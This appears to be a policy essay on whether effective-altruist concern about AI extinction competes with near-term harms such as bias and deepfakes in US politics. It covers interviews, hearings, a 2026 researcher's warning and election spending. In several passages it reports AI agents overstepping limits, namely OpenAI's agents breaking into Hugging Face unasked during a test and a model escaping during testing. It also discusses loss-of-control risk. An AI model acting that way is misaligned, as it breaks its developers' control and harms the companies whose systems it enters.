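Soon after *Politico*'s reports on EA-linked staff, VentureBeat asked people outside effective altruism about the movement's influence. Four of them worked on policy, security or political risk.

Ian Bremmer made the clearest case for conflict. He runs Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy that had just ranked "ungoverned AI" fourth among the dangers of 2024. He said that once people treat the end of the world as a realistic possibility, "logically every other kind of ...".

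That is a claim about goals, and it holds for anyone who ranks risks purely by how bad they are, but governments rarely do. A health department that knows a pandemic could kill millions still inspects restaurants, because inspections are cheap and prevent illnesses that pandemic planning won't. Under Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit approach, governments would likewise adopt every measure that is worth its cost. Bremmer's logic therefore fits strict longtermists much better than it fits officials.

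Bremmer's practical request was more persuasive. He wanted developers to test how the ordinary use of a model affects social behaviour and children's development, and he had seen "very little of that" from effective altruists. The lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI have made this look like good advice. But he was not hostile to the other agenda, and he rejected the charge that people who want to secure model weights care only about business.

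Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND, considered effective altruism a distraction, along with effective accelerationism, whose followers want AI to advance as fast as possible. He told VentureBeat that neither was "particularly helpful" because both rest on a small group's assumptions, while "there are very real problems today".

Posard's complaint is about attention, and he is right that a quarrel between two subcultures can waste officials' time. But a small group can be correct, and an official can ask whether a model helps people make weapons without reading any philosophy. Posard also had reason to defend his employer, RAND, which had taken millions from Open Philanthropy. He insisted that anyone who tried to push an ideology at RAND would fail because of its diversity of thought. His interview is mild evidence for that, since he publicly criticised a donor's philosophy in it.

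Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, objected to the idea that effective altruists had taught Washington about AI risk. He said officials at the department were working on AI "long before self-promoted 'effective altruists' stumbled into Washington policymaking circles", and that anyone who thought those officials had been duped was wrong.

The record partly supports him. The Pentagon issued a policy on autonomous weapons in 2012 and adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020. These dealt with the reliability of military systems rather than superintelligence, so effective altruists may still have brought that subject to some offices. Beall was by then running Gladstone AI, which sells AI training and testing to government and industry. He stressed that it took no philanthropic money or venture capital, but a company that sells tests would benefit from a law that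 requires them.

Dan deBeaubien, who led AI research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, reported no conflict. He knew of effective altruism but seemed to think it was a group concerned with AI ethics in general. He worried about what happens when employees use chatbots at work, and said he didn't think much about AI taking over. That division of labour was reasonable in January 2024, but it is harder to maintain now that AI agents have broken into other companies' systems, because a corporate security team has to deal with such a break-in whatever it thinks about extinction.

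The article also quoted founders of two AI companies that compete with Anthropic. Their views are better considered separately from those of the policy specialists because frontier rules would affect their businesses. Nick Frosst of Cohere did not think large language models posed an existential threat, and he criticised effective altruists for assuming they can put a number on the good they do. Yoav Shoham of AI21 Labs saw both "thoughtful attention to responsible use of AI" and "less grounded fear-mongering".

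### Loss of control reaches Congress

Some people who put superintelligence first also acknowledge present harms. Hammond, a think-tank researcher whom congressional staff consult about AI, wrote in *Politico Magazine* in 2023 that new AI tools could spread misinformation, disrupt jobs and hide unfairness. He ranked the danger of a superintelligent machine working against its creators above all of these because of its scale and the difficulty of fixing it. He and someone like Bremmer disagree about priorities, but both could support the same deepfake bill.

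Members of Congress were slower to discuss the subject in public. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a June 2025 hearing on AI held by the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, where Beall testified. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, cited his testimony that superintelligence is among the largest existential threats and asked whether China, Russia or even the United States might lose control of its own systems. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it's safe", and he promised an AGI Safety Act. Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

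Ro Khanna brought up outside verification of safety standards, and Seth Moulton proposed something like the Geneva Conventions for the most extreme uses of AI. The newsletter Transformer expressed cautious optimism that this wave of concern would last longer than the similar one in 2023. It also noted that Congress seemed ready that same week to suspend state AI laws for a decade.

The hearing is weak evidence that existential risk distracts policymakers from near-term harms, because a committee set up to study China would not have spent the day on biased hiring software anyway. Loss of control over AI came up in time that members had already set aside for China. Still, few of them would have heard much there about AI's effects on job applicants.

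In September 2025, Nicol Turner Lee, who directs the Center for Technology Innovation at the Brookings Institution, told another House subcommittee about that kind of harm. *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee* (Turner Lee, 2025) described a child-welfare tool that disproportionately flagged Black families for neglect investigations. Social workers disagreed with its risk scores about a third of the time. Turner Lee also described older people who lost their savings to scammers using cloned voices, and opposed any pause on state AI laws.

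But one of the three things Turner Lee asked Congress to consider was monitoring AI's unknowns for the sake of safety and security. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* suggests telling the AI camps apart by their vocabulary, since some speak of safety and others of ethics, security or economics. That method would be hard to apply to Turner Lee, who uses all four vocabularies and says that bias in fields like health care and criminal justice can be "catastrophic" for many people.

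At a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable in April 2026, members raised both agendas, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, worried that federal employees might be giving chatbots sensitive government data. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether it should be illegal to use AI to put a person's likeness into pornography. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, brought up energy use and the climate. Then Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether, in the AI race, "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

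The guests answered him differently:

- Robert Atkinson, who founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, said, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He nevertheless wanted the federal government to "seriously fund AI safety research".
- Beall warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not act on key national security concerns. He had become president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, so by then persuading Congress was his job.
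- Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, told members that voters look to them for protection, "not for companies, to step up".

Atkinson's answer is the most informative about overlap, because he rejects the prediction that motivates many effective altruists but still wants money for the research they fund. He says people need to know much more about how the models work, and that knowledge would be just as useful to an auditor looking for bias. Overton's point about trust also applies to both agendas, because a company can break a promise about teenagers as easily as one about dangerous models.

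The roundtable held no votes, though, so members didn't have to choose between a bill on deepfakes and one on frontier AI. One member, Maxwell Frost of Florida, doubted that Congress would pass sensible safeguards of either kind.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argued in 2023 that a global AI regulator would be unwise and that efforts to reduce one existential risk can create others. His argument opposes some controls on frontier AI but gives no particular support to people who want bias audits.

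### Coxon's warning

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic after four months, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that Coxon gave up his equity when he left. Several current employees backed him, including Evan Hubinger, who replied, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

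*Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of extinction at more than 10%. Researchers had discussed such numbers for years, and inside a laboratory they can be shorthand for deep uncertainty. People elsewhere took the estimate as a safety warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares hearing it to hearing from Boeing's safety chief, just before takeoff, that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

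Coxon's critics focused on his credentials. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* complains that news coverage left out that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months. That is a good reason to doubt that he knew the company's secrets, but his main claim was about what AI developers believe, and colleagues who were still there confirmed it. Their agreement doesn't show that the belief is true, but it makes it harder to dismiss Coxon, who gave up money to speak, as a lone crank.

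Coxon also reached a Congress that had been hearing similar warnings for months. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that some AI safety researchers had turned to persuading the public, including Jeffrey Ladish of the non-profit Palisade Research, who by April had appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders. In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Within days of Coxon's post, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for action.

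| Member | Response in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ted Lieu, Democrat, California | Promoted his "kill switch" bill and privately proposed a select committee on AI |
| Nathaniel Moran, Republican, Texas | Co-sponsored Lieu's bill, but said "we need AI to flourish" and called for prudent policymaking |
| Bernie Sanders, independent, Vermont | Promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence |
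| Ruben Gallego, Democrat, Arizona | Proposed a bipartisan select committee |
| Anna Paulina Luna, Republican, Florida | Asked for a special session of Congress on AI |
| Josh Hawley, Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, Democrat | Asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to evaluate AI systems |
| Senior Democrat on a committee, anonymous | Said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong" |

Hawley and Blumenthal used near-term evidence to argue for a frontier AI law. In their letter, which Solender (2026) obtained and reported on in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, they wrote that recent hacking by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. This makes sense politically, because a colleague who thinks extinction is science fiction can still vote to prevent more hacking.

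In 2024, by contrast, a loose lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta pressed Congress to see AI more as a business opportunity than an existential danger. The campaign led some important lawmakers to tone down their warnings, according to the *Politico* report quoted in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. The existential-risk agenda's competitors for lawmakers' attention that year were technology companies, which were not asking Congress to focus on civil rights instead.

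The anonymous Democrat was sceptical because, in this lawmaker's experience, people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Discounting such predictions is sensible for a busy office, but it would also mean dismissing a correct one. The lawmaker did agree that Congress needed a better understanding of AI.

### Who has time to work on this?

The same lawmaker described the problem of limited time most plainly, telling Solender that having committee staff learn about AI in depth "would be a waste" if a select committee could do that work for them. The lawmaker rejected Coxon's prediction but still supported a new committee to look into it, because this would leave existing staff free for other work.

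A select committee could reduce competition between the agendas in this way, but most bills would still go to the standing committees unless the House gave the new panel the power to write legislation. Some members privately objected that it could intrude on their jurisdiction. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, had not decided whether to create one if they won a majority. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), Democrats then gained more than 40 House seats in November, so he now faces that choice.

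In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Max Moran (2026) proposes that Congress rebuild the technical advisory staff it abolished in 1995. This would help with both agendas, since the same staff could explain a hiring algorithm to one committee and a frontier model to another. It would also address a complaint about trust, because members would depend less on experts funded by companies or foundations.

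The House's plans that month don't fit well with the hypothesis that talk of extinction distracts Congress from near-term harms. When Coxon posted his warning, the House had only a few working days left before the election. Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres, a near-term issue. It was the only AI bill he planned to bring to a vote that week, when talk of extinction was at its height. He showed no interest in a broader AI law and said on CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation". A single week can't settle the matter, and Johnson's choice reflects his views on regulation more than any careful weighing of harms. But it is hard to see how he could have ignored talk of extinction so easily if it had taken over Congress.

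Many Democrats spoke of AI as a task for 2027. Joe Morelle of New York wanted it to be "one of our top priorities in the next Congress". If it becomes one, the two agendas may compete more directly for hearings and votes than they did in 2026, when leaders gave little time to either.

### Use the laws that already exist

*The American Prospect*, a left-wing magazine, argued that Democrats were overreacting. The line above its 15 September article by Wimbish and Dayen read, "Why panic when you could just use existing laws?" They call mass panic the worst setting for making sound public policy. They suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI are spending money so fast that finances may explain the companies' calls for a slowdown better than safety does. They also object to Amodei's proposal that the biggest companies coordinate their pace, which they see as the start of a cartel.

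The cartel argument is strong. An agreement among competitors to release products more slowly would normally raise serious antitrust questions, and customers would have good reason to ask who benefits. But the argument doesn't show that nobody should slow down. If a government set the pace by law, companies wouldn't need a private agreement, although they would lobby over the terms.

The financial argument is about trust and is harder to test. A company short of money might want its rivals to slow down too. It might also want to sell shares quickly, yet Sam Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of "everything happening with safety". He may have been sincere, or safety may have been a respectable excuse for a delay the company wanted anyway.

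Whether existing laws are enough depends on the harm. AI Now Institute's *Experts say AI poses extinction level of risk* reports that Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, former Federal Trade Commission officials who went on to lead the institute, argued in 2023 that the agency could already act against AI companies over consumer harm and competition. Turner Lee lists housing, credit and employment laws that already forbid discrimination by software. Center for American Progress' *Taking further agency action on AI* finds wide agreement that officials should use such laws where possible, but says what this means in practice is "murky".

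Existing law deals less well with AI agents. The main federal hacking statute applies to people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without permission. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, nobody at OpenAI had asked them to, so a prosecutor would struggle to show intent. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, but only after the break-in. No consumer-protection statute lets an official inspect a model in advance to check whether it would attempt a break-in.

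Enforcement also requires agencies that can carry it out. Myers West herself has warned that many agencies need more money to take on AI and that court challenges are narrowing their powers, according to AI Now Institute's *AI could disrupt the election*. Turner Lee likewise told Congress that pressure on independent agencies and limits on the states would make existing laws harder to apply. An official who relies on those laws therefore still has to ask Congress for at least funding.

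Industry groups draw a very different conclusion from the same premise. NetChoice (2023), which represents large technology companies, matched harms such as hiring bias, deceptive marketing and deepfakes with agencies and laws that could already deal with them. It concluded that the United States "does not need bigger government". The *Prospect* calls for regulators to use their powers, while NetChoice mainly wants Congress not to create new ones. Someone who says that existing laws are enough does not necessarily support enforcing them.

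The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, takes a related position. It notes that Congress hears both utopian promises and predictions of doom, and advises lawmakers to regulate how people use AI rather than the tools themselves. Lawmakers worried about privacy, for example, should pass a strong privacy law. This is good advice for most near-term harms, and it avoids burdening researchers and small developers. But rules on use would not address the damage done by a model that escapes during its developer's own testing, before any customer has used it.

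The two approaches can be combined. Tech Policy Press' *Congress should pass AI law to reassure the public* argues that Congress should affirm that existing consumer-protection law applies to AI and also protect the public from catastrophic harms. The *Prospect*'s case for enforcement does not rule out doing both. Its writers mainly object to legislating in a panic while the companies help write the rules.

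### The administration's campaign against effective altruism

Trump and his officials reacted to the September warnings by attacking the people who gave them. On 14 September Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world was a hoax, and compared it to the Russia investigation and his own impeachments. Scribner reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has accused effective altruism of "sanctimonious rhetoric", according to Forlini. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes how, by 17 September, the administration was running memes that promoted AI and cast effective altruists as the enemy.

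The following week, a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump circulated in the White House, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The memo claims that effective altruists "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that they put foreigners before citizens, shrimp before families and "future hypothetical people over the living". It names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network.

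Some of this crudely expresses a real disagreement about goals. Effective altruists count a foreigner's wellbeing equally with a citizen's, and strong longtermists give enormous weight to people who don't exist yet. Voters are entitled to reject both ideas. But Shulman and Thornley's argument depends on neither, and the memo gives an "America First" official no reason to reject that argument.

The rest is about whether to trust Anthropic. Readers may be somewhat skeptical when the Amodeis deny being effective altruists, given the company's many ties to the movement. But the memo's case against Anthropic shows at most that its leaders associate with unpopular people, which has no bearing on whether a model can hack a power company.

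The administration's complaints are also hard to reconcile. In his post, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Two months later, Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. A rule can hardly both bankrupt the leading AI companies and protect their profits. Perhaps Trump had a long pause in mind and Sacks a licensing system, in which case the two complaints should be judged separately.

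Officials also had practical reasons for their hostility. They feared falling behind China, and according to Forlini they worried that slower AI development could bring down a stock market that AI shares had lifted. Anthropic had already fallen out with the administration that year. The White House still told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors, so Trump's officials seem to dislike safety testing less than the people calling for it.

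If the campaign succeeds, it could also hurt the near-term agenda. Forlini reports that some people fear the attacks will break up the common ground that was forming on AI rules. A Republican who comes to associate AI safety with a left-leaning movement may become warier of any AI bill, including one about children's chatbots. Alternatively, near-term advocates might benefit from pointing out that they have no ties to effective altruism. There is no good evidence yet for either effect.

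Critics on the left dislike effective altruism for other reasons. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (*The Nation*), Futrelle (2026) writes that the movement's excesses are far worse than the "doomerism" Trump complains about. In *AI Safety Needs More Evidence and Less Fruitcake Speculation* (the *Prospect*), Cooper (2026) objects to governing on the basis of "imaginary stories" that "strange nerds" spread online. One Democratic donor told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous", though the donor has invested in an AI company and may have money at stake.

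Cooper's demand for evidence is fair, and many safety researchers would agree with it. The insult adds nothing, because the test results from METR and the UK AI Security Institute would be just as good however strange the testers were. Conservatives have asked about funding instead, as Crozier (2026) does in the *Washington Examiner* article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. A group's funding is a good reason to ask for disclosure and check its claims closely, but someone still has to do that checking.

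### Alliances that don't follow the two agendas

Paul Barrett, a commentator on technology policy, calls the executives' warnings a "misdirection play". In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) objects that the executives describe an existential threat from their own products as if they were bystanders and someone else should prevent it. That is a reasonable complaint about responsibility, but the article opens with an event that counts against misdirection. On 12 September, Barrett's neighbours in New Jersey met their representative, Analilia Mejia, and asked her about both the resources that data centres use and machines that improve themselves, so the warnings had not made these voters forget about data centres. This was only one meeting, and people who go to such meetings follow the news more closely than most.

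The right is also divided. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes Republicans who worry about AI's effects on children, families and local communities, and who want to limit minors' access to chatbots or restrict data centres. They include Hawley, Florida governor Ron DeSantis and Utah governor Spencer Cox. Attacking effective altruism does not answer these concerns, because they do not depend on caring about the far future.

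Gage, who runs the Higher Ground Institute, divides AI politics into six factions instead of two. The "AI Safety" faction fears catastrophe and wants binding rules for frontier companies. The "AI Ethics" faction is closest to the civil-rights side of the near-term agenda. "AI Populists", who include tech workers and teachers' unions, think the main problem is who controls AI. "MAGA Populists" distrust large technology companies and have turned against data centres. The "Tech Right" wants few rules, and "Pragmatists" mostly work on the text of bills.

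In the 2026 midterms, the safety and populist groups were on the same side more often than not. By 6 November, their political committees had spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million from the Tech Right. The Tech Right lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, and all ten candidates the populists opposed lost. Gage warns against attributing too much of this to the money, because most of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats did very well. The allies also differed over tactics. The safety groups, funded largely by Anthropic, backed candidates from both parties, while one of the populists' stated aims is to make the AI industry's money a political liability.

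The AI Ethics faction spent nothing on the elections, and this gap in spending may be the most plausible way for money to create a conflict between the agendas. A new member of Congress will probably take calls from a safety group or teachers' union that helped pay for the campaign, and nobody who works mainly on biased lending software contributed.
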